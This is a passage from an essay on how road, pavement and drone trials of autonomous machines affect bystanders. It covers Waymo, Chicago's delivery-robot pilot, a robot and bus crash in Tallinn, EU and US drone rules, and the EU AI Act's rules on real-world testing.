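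The UK government's 2022 advice gives more attention to these pedestrians. It recommends that testers talk to local communities before a trial and consider their views when setting its times, places and maximum speeds. It also recommends labelling the cars and publicising trials in the area. In a survey cited in the advice, 86% of respondents agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. But the advice acknowledges that labels might lead companies to expect other people to keep out of the way. Labels could also change how people behave around the cars and so distort the test data, as signs might have done in the New York plazas.

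The advice also warns that a trial can gradually turn into a commercial service. It calls for new safety assessments when a company removes the safety operator, greatly increases the number of cars or starts carrying customers. Uber's switch from two people to one in each car was a smaller change, but it should have prompted the company to consider a new safety assessment. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles.

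### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo now has the best evidence for the claim that testing saves lives. In September 2026 the company announced that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's estimate of 841 fewer crashes. The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with roughly 1,025 for human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports an even larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists, so people outside the cars seem to have benefited most.

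Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on which human drivers it compares its cars with. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, two separate analyses make it likely that Waymo's cars crash less often than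 human drivers.

Deaths are much harder to measure because they are so rare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 2018 toll works out at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

P = e^(−λm)

At the human death rate, the chance of driving without a death falls below 5% only after about 265 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. Uber's 50,000 laps of the Tempe loop come to about 560,000 miles.

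California's 50,000-mile minimum can't establish safety by itself either. At the human injury rate implied by Waymo's figures, a car would average about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. A prototype five times as dangerous would still have roughly a 40% chance of finishing without one. Regulators therefore have to judge an early prototype by its safeguards, such as how well its operators pay attention and whether its backup brakes work.

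One company's success also doesn't show that another company's prototype is safe. Waymo's record comes from its own software, sensors and procedures, after years of testing. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, so neither built a comparable record. Any comparison of the benefits and harms of road tests should include the companies that gave up as well as the one that succeeded.

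Even a mature service can run into trouble in new conditions. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide, the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California.

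Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its injury statistics. But a car that drives into a closure can kill road workers, who rely on the closure to keep traffic away. The restriction covers both Waymo's driverless-testing permit and its commercial permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Arizona suspended Uber's tests only after a death, whereas California restricted Waymo six days after the cars entered the closure, before anyone was hurt.

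## Delivery robots on public pavements

Small delivery robots are much less dangerous than cars, but they drive on pavements, where people don't expect to meet vehicles. Many used to work on university campuses, but King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reports that Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, is moving its 1,200 campus robots to cities. A campus usually has a single owner who can end a trial at short notice, and most people there are young and mobile. On a city pavement, the robots share the space with everyone who uses the street, and it is less clear who can stop them.

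### Chicago's pilot

In July 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed letting companies deliver food with small robots on Chicago's pavements and crossings, and the City Council approved a pilot that year. The Department of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection licenses the companies and runs the pilot jointly with the Department of Transportation (City of Chicago, 2022). The companies hold an "emerging business permit", which, according to Smart Cities Connect, the city created for ideas that fit no existing licence.

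Coco Robotics received its licence in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched in September 2025. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* puts the combined size of the two fleets at about 100 robots. Serve's robots routinely drive themselves, while people at Coco monitor its robots remotely and can help steer them.

Two tests are happening at once. The city is testing whether robots can replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", as the transportation department put it in CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The companies are also testing and improving their software. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and Coco uses its growing video collection to help build a model for autonomous navigation. After robots crashed into bus shelters in 2026, Serve's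 chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the company had immediately begun changing how its robots behaved near shelters. The companies' testing could continue past the end date of the city's test, for as long as the robots keep encountering new situations.

### What the city asked residents, and who can stop the pilot

Chicago planned to consult residents mostly after the robots had arrived. In 2022 an official told Grocery Dive that the city would probably assess the two-year programme halfway through and decide whether to change the rest. The departments would seek as much community engagement as possible, check complaints to the city's 311 non-emergency service, and ask the robot operators and food vendors for their views.

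A complaints line is useful, but it doesn't give people a chance to consent, and they have to know that the city wants to hear from them. Popular Science reports that the city gave robots their own 311 category in December 2025, about a year after Coco's robots first appeared.

The two departments oversee the pilot's permits and can probably revoke them. In an earlier scooter trial under the same type of permit, the city reserved the right to revoke the permit of any company that broke the terms, according to the City of Chicago's *E scooter FAQ* (2019). The pilot cannot continue past May 2027 unless the City Council votes to extend it. This is a good safeguard, because the robots' opponents can end the pilot just by preventing a vote.

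Aldermen, the council members who represent Chicago's wards, also have some influence over deployments. Accounts differ on what Alderman Daniel La Spata did in the 1st Ward in early 2026. Popular Science reports that he temporarily banned both companies from operating there. The petition's website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, quotes a local report of a much weaker restriction, that the companies would not expand service in the ward. Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026) describes such holds as a way to limit deployments in specific areas. Even a complete ban in one ward would do little for residents who work in another.

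### Injuries and obstructions

Anthony Jonas left his apartment in Chicago one morning, turned a corner and stumbled over a robot. His eyelid struck the flag meant to make the robot visible. He needed stitches and still had a scar when he spoke to CBS News, and he was seeking legal action.

Chicago residents had filed more than 350 incident reports about delivery robots by December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, Josh Robertson, who organised the petition, also described reported collisions with people, pets and cyclists. These reports help identify possible problems but can't establish how often they occur, because people who pass a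 robot without trouble have no reason to file a report.

The companies have better data. Their permits require them to report injuries related to the robots, and both say they review the video when someone reports a safety problem. But injury reports would not include blocked pavements, so the public would also need figures for obstructions and for the distance the robots travel. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists inconsistent incident reporting among the general problems with these robots.

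In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot crashed into bus shelters within days of each other. Two city departments described the crashes to Government Technology as robots "making initial contact with the glass". The crashes would have been more serious if someone had been leaning against the glass.

In September several Coco robots blocked a pavement together. Coco told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a deployment error had made them all change route at once as they left their station. The company apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes and added safeguards. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the incident shows that a mistake in shared software can send a whole group of robots to the same place, a risk that human couriers don't pose in the same way.

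### The petition

Robertson liked the robots at first, but he told WBEZ Chicago (2026) that his amusement wore off when his family first had to step out of a robot's way. His petition asks the city to pause the pilot until the departments release their findings on safety and accessibility, hold a public hearing on those findings and the effects on local jobs, and set clear rules. Popular Science describes the petition as a call for a citywide ban, but the published demand is milder. It asks for much of the information anyone would need before agreeing to the pilot.

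The petition had more than 800 signatures in November 2025 and more than 3,600 by mid-February 2026. The signatures came from at least 55 ZIP codes, so the objections extend well beyond a few streets. The signers are still a small share of the city's population of about 2.7 million, and the petition doesn't show what the others think.

The city has not granted the pause. In early December 2026, Serve was expanding into Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on the South Side. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that the service can reach more than 48,000 residents there. Most of these potential customers will probably encounter the robots mainly as pedestrians.

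### The Tallinn crash

The complaints in Chicago came from people who had encountered a robot on the pavement, while a crash in Tallinn, Estonia, hurt people on a bus.

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a robot that Starship operated for the delivery company Bolt entered a crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply but still hit it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

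Wilkins (2026) reports in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* that the municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport, says its driver and other road users saw the robot approaching. The company says the robot then left before the police arrived, which may be an offence for a participant in a traffic accident.

Starship denies this and says its data show the robot waited several minutes in a safe place at the roadside, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company also contacted the police and opened an internal inquiry, as the Macedonian broadcaster Сител's *Робот за достава предизвика сообраќајна несреќа со автобус* reports. Both accounts could be true if the robot waited a few minutes and the police took longer to arrive. A human driver knows to stay after a crash and give his name. Somebody at Starship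 has to do this for the robot, and a passenger who has fallen on the bus has no way of knowing who that is.

Starship attributed the robot's mistake to the evening lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It has directed its robots away from the junction while it investigates. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said there were many lessons to learn but that "exceptional situations do occur". This situation was not very exceptional, since it is dark at six in the evening in Tallinn for much of the winter and illuminated advertisements are common in cities.

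The injured passengers may never have seen the robot. A sign on the pavement would not have warned them, and a low top speed would not have helped, because the danger came from where the robot was. Their injuries were a direct and predictable result of the robot's mistake, since a driver brakes when a robot enters the road, and standing passengers fall. Anyone who assesses a pavement trial should therefore count people in passing vehicles as bystanders. Robots also need a second safeguard at crossings. If the robot had stayed off the road while a bus was approaching, regardless of how it interpreted the traffic light, the bus would not have had to brake.

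How the company treats injured people also matters. After a Starship robot knocked over an Arizona State University employee, a Starship employee asked police for her details so that he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes", according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The insurance information was appropriate, but a discount on future deliveries was an odd offer to someone who may never have been a customer.

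### Why disabled people bear more of the burden

Most people can step around a badly placed robot or off the kerb, but a wheelchair user often can't. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship robot on the kerb ramp ahead of her. She wrote in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019) that the traffic light changed while she was still in the road, and in a panic she forced her chair over the kerb beside the ramp. The university paused the robot trial.

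The ramp was her only easy way off the road, so it didn't help her that the robot was small and stationary. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots can't go faster than 5 mph and that they slow down near pedestrians. Both are sensible precautions against collisions, but neither prevents a robot from stopping in the wrong place. Engineers generally want a robot to stop in uncertain situations, but on a kerb ramp that can be the most dangerous choice.

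Narrow pavements cause a similar problem. Suppose a pavement is 1.5 metres wide and a robot takes up 60 centimetres. If the robot keeps exactly to one edge, 90 centimetres remain, slightly less than the 36 inches (91 centimetres) that US accessibility standards generally require for a route. A walking adult can pass the robot easily. A wheelchair user may just fit, but if a lamp post or rubbish bin is in the way, one of them has to reverse.

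Collisions are also harder to avoid for people who can't move aside quickly. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter collided with a Serve robot in West Hollywood, California, and his video spread widely. In Chicago, Robertson says some of the reports he has received involve people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. A blind pedestrian may not know that a robot is there until her cane or leg touches it.

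The robots also help some disabled people by providing cheap deliveries when getting to a shop is hard. But people who order deliveries may still not want robots on their route to the bus stop, and many of those who have to squeeze past will never order anything. An average across all pedestrians would hide the harm to a few. If 99 people barely notice a robot and one has to turn back, nearly everyone surveyed could say they were satisfied.

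### Making way for robots

Pedestrians who make way for a robot are helping it move smoothly down the street, even if stepping aside is easy for them. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed robots on ordinary streets and analysed in detail how people responded. They found that fleeting adjustments are far more common than deliberate interaction, and that many people virtually ignore the robot. They concluded that people in effect grant robots passage.

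Sometimes people do more, as in Tallinn, where passers-by spontaneously helped delivery robots stuck in the snow (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022, *With a Little Help of Humans*). Both studies examine particular encounters closely, so they are good evidence of how people accommodate robots, but they don't show how much time this takes up across a city.

This help isn't necessarily unpaid labour, even though the company saves money when a stranger frees a robot and it doesn't have to send an employee. People also push strangers' cars out of the snow, and few would call that exploitation. A passer-by can leave a stuck robot where it is, and those who help may enjoy it. Such help seems harmless as long as the robot's need is real, although it can make a fleet look more capable than it is. A regulator should ask how often strangers, as well as employees, had to rescue the robots.

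Stepping aside is harder to justify because people have less choice about it. Robertson told CBS News that his family "instinctively got out of its way". Pedestrians also make way for each other, but each of them has a reason to be there and can expect the same courtesy in return. A robot that always waits for people would return that courtesy, but if it relies on them to clear a path, its operator is using their cooperation to make a delivery to someone else. Most people lose only a second or two, which is too little to require consent. Objecting becomes reasonable when the fleet is large or when the person stepping aside has a walking frame.

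Passers-by may also contribute data, because Coco's cameras film people as they move around its robots, and that footage can help to train the software. In October 2026, residents filed two class actions that accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. An unusually strict Illinois law requires companies to inform people and obtain a written release before they collect scans of face geometry. No court has yet found that either company collected such scans. If a court did, the company would have to stop scanning faces, because it could hardly collect signatures from everyone on the pavement.

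### The British dispute

In October 2026, Living Streets, a British charity that campaigns for pedestrians, called for a ban on delivery robots on UK pavements. In Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), the group says the robots already operate in Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol and Cambridge. London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham were due to follow. Living Streets considers the robots a dangerous obstacle for all pedestrians, especially disabled people, blind people and families with young children. It wants all robot deliveries to stop until the issue has been properly debated and decided.

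The group cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said that delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and those with mobility difficulties. The group did not give the poll's sample size or dates. Even if the sample was good, many of those polled have probably never encountered a delivery robot, and almost any new object on a pavement "could" cause problems for a blind person. A survey of disabled residents in Milton Keynes, where Starship's robots have operated since 2018, would be more informative.

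Living Streets and the government also give different accounts of who approved the existing schemes. The group says that the UK government neither took part in them nor approved them, and that no laws govern the robots. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in July that the robots operate in partnership with the relevant local authority. Both can be true, since a council can work with a company without national approval. Lightwood also said that new trials under the Regulating for Growth Bill were meant to create "a clear, lawful route to market", which suggests that the present route is not entirely clear. Local leaders would decide whether and how to run a trial, and the government has promised detailed public consultation before any permanent regulations.

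The companies argue that robots can replace car and van trips, support local restaurants and travel slowly enough to be safe. The food delivery company Deliveroo plans to use robots made by Coco, starting in Canary Wharf in London. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, says that objections are easy to think of on paper, but the robots blend in once people see them on the streets.

He has a point, because people often worry about new machines and then get used to them. But by October 2026 Coco's robots had been in Chicago for nearly two years, and residents had reported many of the problems that Living Streets fears. Robots may also seem to blend in partly because pedestrians make room for them. The environmental argument is better, but it depends on which trips the robots replace. A robot takes a vehicle off the road if it replaces a van, but only adds one to the pavement if it replaces a bicycle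 courier.

Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes in 2021, and San Francisco has restricted them. A ban would protect pedestrians from the robots, but it would also prevent anyone from learning whether better rules could make them acceptable, such as keeping them off narrow pavements and forbidding them to wait on kerb ramps. A limited trial seems reasonable where the council can stop it quickly and publishes the results, including obstructions. Lightwood told Parliament that a key part of the trials would be understanding the effect on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable. Researchers who only watch the pavement will miss some of those people, because a wheelchair user who has had to turn back twice may now take another route.

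## Drone flights over people who are not involved

Drone law has a category for bystanders, which the rules for delivery robots and test cars mostly lack. The EU calls them "uninvolved persons". *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the same term, describes protecting them as the "primary focus" of the rules. Purpose matters much less in drone law than under the US research rules. A university testing new navigation software generally owes the people below the same protection as a photographer filming a wedding does.

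### Who counts as involved

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* defines uninvolved persons as people who are not participating in the drone operation or who are not aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A person therefore counts as involved only if they both participate and know the instructions and precautions. For example, a helper who carries the batteries but missed the safety briefing is still uninvolved.

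EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* (2020), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, sets three conditions for becoming involved:

1. The person explicitly consents to being part of the operation, for example to the drone flying overhead.
2. The operator or pilot tells the person what to do in an emergency.
3. The person is not too busy to check where the drone is and get out of its way.

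The operator needs consent from each person individually, so a notice about the drone on a concert ticket is not enough. The third condition, that the person be able to keep watching the drone, goes beyond informed consent in research, which doesn't require this of subjects. Suppose a team tests a self-steering survey drone over a building site, and a bricklayer signs a consent form and attends the briefing. She can't watch the drone while laying bricks, so she still counts as uninvolved.

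EASA also counts the driver of a car under a drone as uninvolved, because the drone could distract the driver and cause a crash without touching the car. The bus passengers in Tallinn were hurt in a similarly indirect way.

The US counterpart of an involved person is someone "directly participating" in the operation, which essentially means the crew, such as the pilot and an observer. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, as reproduced on the drone lawyer's website Rupprecht Law, prohibits flying a small drone over anyone else unless they are under a roof or in a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection, or the flight fits one of four categories.

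Consent alone doesn't seem to make anyone a direct participant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out the four categories in its 2021 rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People*. During the consultation, a drone school proposed a new status for people who knew the risks, had consented and could follow emergency procedures. The FAA did not adopt this status, which is close to the European idea of an involved person. A builders' association asked the agency to confirm that workers on a construction site count as participants, and the FAA replied that some might not. The bricklayer would probably be a bystander in both systems, but her protection would differ between them.

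### Distances and crowds in Europe

In the EU, anyone may fly a drone of less than 25 kilograms without prior authorisation if they keep it in sight, below 120 metres and within limits that become stricter as the drone gets heavier. Drones under 250 grams may fly over uninvolved people. The pilot of a drone in the next class, C1, must reasonably expect not to fly over uninvolved people, and must keep the time short if it happens. A C2 drone, which weighs less than four kilograms, must stay at least 30 metres from them horizontally, or five metres in low-speed mode. Pilots of heavier drones must fly where they expect to endanger no uninvolved person, and stay at least 150 metres from homes, businesses and recreational areas.

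None of these drones may fly over an assembly of people, which the regulation defines as a gathering so dense that people can't move away. A packed railway platform may therefore qualify even if a long beach with far more people does not. The FAA has declined to define its own term, "open-air assembly", and decides case by case, considering the density of people and the size of the area. The European definition seems better because it depends on whether people could escape a falling drone.

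Operators who want to exceed these limits generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Among other things, they must consider how far the people at risk can assess and control that risk. Section 46.111 of the Common Rule doesn't require this for bystanders. The question is useful for any test in a shared space, because a tester can answer it even when nobody can ask those people for consent.

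### The four US categories

The rule took effect on April 21, 2021, according to the FAA's *Operations Over People General Overview*. Before then, operators needed an individual waiver to fly over bystanders in the open. The energy limits in categories 2 and 3 are in foot-pounds, each equal to about 1.36 joules.

| Category | Condition for the drone | Flight over bystanders | Flight over crowds |
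|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) | Allowed | Sustained flight only with remote identification |
| 2 | Injures less than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds | Allowed | Sustained flight only with remote identification |
| 3 | Injures less than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds | Sustained flight only on a closed site where everyone has had notice | Prohibited |
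| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate that doesn't rule out such flights | Allowed within the certificate's limits | Sustained flight only with remote identification |

Sustained flight includes hovering or circling above people. Remote identification is a radio signal that identifies the drone. Drones in the first three categories cannot have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

For categories 2 and 3, someone, usually the manufacturer, must test the drone by a method that the FAA accepts and declare that it complies. The FAA can inspect the evidence and withdraw its acceptance. Anyone who modifies the drone beyond what its operating instructions allow must submit a new declaration before flying it over people. Installing new software doesn't require a new declaration if the instructions permit it.

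That exception is less worrying for a drone than it would be for a car, because bad software may make a drone crash more often but doesn't make it heavier. Unless the software also controls a speed or height limit that the declaration depends on, the injury limit still protects people from unforeseen faults, which is a great advantage in a test.

### How hard a falling drone hits

Suppose a drone weighing 0.454 kilograms, or one pound, hits someone at 15 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, it would reach that speed after falling about 11.5 metres. Its kinetic energy is:

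E = ½mv² = ½ × 0.454 × 15² ≈ 51 joules ≈ 38 foot-pounds

The limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds are about 15 and 34 joules, so the drone carries more energy than either. A steel weight of the same mass would reach the lower limit after falling 3.3 metres and the higher one after 7.6 metres.

But the drone may still qualify for category 2, because the rule limits the injury it causes, not the energy it carries before impact. The drone must injure a person less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 foot-pounds. A drone's plastic arms bend and break, and it may glance off, so only part of its energy passes to the person.

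ASSURE, a research alliance that the FAA funds, studied how drone impacts differ from those of rigid objects. It ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 kinds of drone, using crash test dummies first and then human cadavers. The FAA calculated from the results that a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, would have to strike a head with 130 foot-pounds of energy to cause the same injury as a rigid object at 11 foot-pounds, and with 220 to match one at 25. These figures apply to one orientation of the drone, and ASSURE found that small changes in orientation greatly altered how much energy reached the person. A test method therefore has to cover the orientations in which a drone is most likely to hit somebody.

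Manufacturers complained that the limits were too strict because they came from safety standards for debris from rocket launches and missile tests. The FAA agreed that drones don't behave like shrapnel, but pointed out that this is why the rule compares injuries. EASA asked the FAA to raise its limit to 80 joules, the European figure for C1 drones. The FAA refused because those drones must also meet requirements for structure, navigation and data links. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because European pilots aren't allowed to plan flights over uninvolved people with C1 drones.

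New York City had the opposite worry and asked what the limits would mean for infants and elderly people. The FAA answered that the 11 foot-pound limit averages the risk across different populations. That is a weak answer, because an impact that would only bruise an average adult could injure a baby much more seriously. This is less of a problem for the contact limits for workplace robots, because babies are rarely in workplaces.

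The FAA also relied on its experience with waivers. Between 2016 and September 2020 it issued 175 waivers for flights over people, and none of the holders reported injuring anyone on the ground. This is encouraging, but the FAA did not say how many flights the holders made, and it had examined each applicant individually, so the record is weak evidence of how often routine flights would hurt people.

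Several commenters objected that the injury limits ignore how likely a drone is to crash. The FAA responded by adding category 4, in which an airworthiness certificate provides evidence of reliability. An operator can thus protect bystanders either by making a crash less harmful or by showing that one is unlikely.

### How consent relaxes the limit

European and US rules both strictly limit how a drone flight may expose people who haven't agreed to it, and relax those limits for people who are informed and involved. In Europe, a C2 drone must keep its distance from uninvolved people but may fly over someone who has consented, knows the emergency instructions and is watching it. In the US, the injury limits don't apply to direct participants. People who have received notice on a closed site get intermediate protection, since a drone may hover over them under the 25 foot-pound limit instead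 of the 11 foot-pound one.

The higher limit reduces protection for bystanders. The eCFR's current *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations* requires manufacturers to warn the public about any safety defect that raises the chance of a death above a low level. In category 2, the FAA also applies this test to serious injuries.

The European conditions justify relaxing the limit better than a notice does, because they also reduce the risk. Someone who is watching a drone and knows what to do can step aside if it falls. A notice at the gate may make people more alert, but it doesn't ensure that they watch the drone.

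One commenter asked the FAA to require consent on closed sites. The agency refused, saying that notice is enough for people "who choose to assume the risk" of being there. This is reasonable for a visitor who can come back another day, but a bricklayer working on the site can avoid the drone only by leaving work. The FAA also declined to set special standards for construction sites and left the details to whoever is responsible for safety there.

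The European approach also has a drawback. Since few people can work and watch a drone at the same time, a tester on a busy site has to use a very light drone, keep it away from the workers or apply for an authorisation. But the tester doesn't have to give up the test just because getting consent is impractical.

### Noise, filming and fear

A drone that hovers outside someone's bedroom window every night could satisfy every US injury limit. The FAA said it had no authority to regulate privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had warned that drones over protests could discourage free speech, and wanted people to be warned in advance. The FAA replied that this was outside the rule's scope, although operators still have to obey privacy laws.

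European law requires operators to register even a very light drone if it has a sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is a toy, and lets countries restrict flights in particular areas for privacy reasons. EASA's *Flying Drones close to people* also tells pilots to keep their distance, partly out of respect for privacy. But a person on the ground can't learn from a registration number whether the drone is filming or what will happen to the footage.

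The FAA has authority over noise, but it set no noise limit in 2021 because it had few measurements of drone noise and almost no data on how drones flying nearby affect people. Fear is harder to regulate, and neither the American injury limits nor the European distances measure it. A person who ducks when a drone passes overhead has been affected by the flight, even if it posed no danger.

The US rule doesn't guarantee compensation either. The FAA said it could not require liability insurance, so an injured bystander may have to sue an operator who can't pay.

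### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

These protections depend partly on a pilot who can see the drone and the people near it. When commenters asked how pilots would know whether a drone was directly above someone, the FAA answered that pilots must keep the drone in sight anyway. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this requirement seriously limits drone use in disasters, when the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles.

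In the EU, operators can apply for an authorisation for such flights or declare that they will follow a standard scenario. One scenario covers drones up to three metres across, flown over ground where the operator can keep out everyone who isn't involved.

In the US, most commercial operators still need an individual waiver to fly drones beyond the operator's line of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to make these flights routine. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that the proposal covers uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying. Drones would have to stay within 400 feet of the ground and take off from places with controlled access. According to DroneXL (2026), the government missed a February 2026 deadline for the final rule, largely because of a dispute over whether drones or crewed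 aircraft should give way. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the rule for White House review on July 10 without making its contents public. The rule was still under review on December 3, with another deadline due that month, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The proposal would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), compared with 55 pounds under Part 107, according to the drone software company AirData. An injury limit could hardly protect anyone from a machine of that size, because a rigid object weighing 600 kilograms carries 25 foot-pounds at a third of a metre per second, much slower than walking pace. The safety of people below would have to depend on keeping the drone in the air or away from them.

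### Is there an impact energy for software?

Impact energy is a convenient basis for a limit because a laboratory can measure it on a dummy before a drone flies over bystanders. The result applies, at least roughly, to whoever is below. A similar limit for software agents would let testers cap the harm to people and organisations that haven't consented, even without knowing who they will be.

Testers can already count an agent's messages, cap its spending and restrict its access to other systems. But an action's size is a poor guide to its harm. A thousand requests may make no difference to a large website but overwhelm a small one, and a single command can delete a company's records if the agent has the right password. The harm also depends on whether the company has a backup, which the tester usually can't know. What could a tester measure beforehand to put an upper limit on the harm to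 a stranger's systems, and what would serve as the crash test dummy?

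## The EU AI Act's consent rule for real-world testing

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires consent for certain tests but sets no injury limit like the one in the drone rules. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before release, and Article 61 requires them to obtain informed consent from the "subjects" of the test. Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The consent rule doesn't cover most AI systems, because most aren't high-risk, and the Act doesn't make clear whether someone who merely walks past a robot is a subject.

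### Which tests the rule covers

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act*, 2024). Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system in one of these products is generally high-risk if people's safety depends on it and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

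Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system is released, so a company can try out hiring software on invented applications without following the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing, outside a laboratory or simulation, that uses the system for its intended purpose in order to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

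A firm could argue that its trial lacks that last element and is ordinary development work, because it tests whether customers like the service, not whether the service complies with the Act. A court should reject this argument, since almost any trial could escape the rule that way. Universities have a better argument. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the exception for real-world testing limits only Article 2(8). If researchers built a self-driving trash barrel purely to study people's reactions, the Act might not apply to it even in a crowded plaza.

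### The conditions in Article 60

Suppose a software company wants to test a program that ranks job applications, using a real employer's vacancies. Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the company must first submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces product rules. The plan describes the test's aims and methods, where and how long it will run, which population it covers and how the company will monitor it.

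The national authority has to approve the test plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved in countries whose law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere the company has to wait for an authorisation. Tacit approval is a weak point because an understaffed authority can approve a test by leaving the plan unread. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, refers to delays in setting up the national authorities. The Commission must specify in more detail what a plan should contain, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet.

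The company then registers the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists the contents of an entry, including an identification number, the names and contact details of those involved, and a summary of the plan. A company from outside the EU needs a legal representative there. The software company and the employer must also sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities.

The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people with the power to act must oversee the test. Subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability must receive "appropriate" protection, which the article does not define.

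It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. If the system wrongly rejects a job applicant and the employer meanwhile hires somebody else, putting her back on the shortlist doesn't help, so the employer should check the rejections before filling the post.

Subjects may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and may have their personal data deleted. The authority can inspect the test unannounced. According to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 76*, it can also suspend, end or change the test, but must give its reasons.

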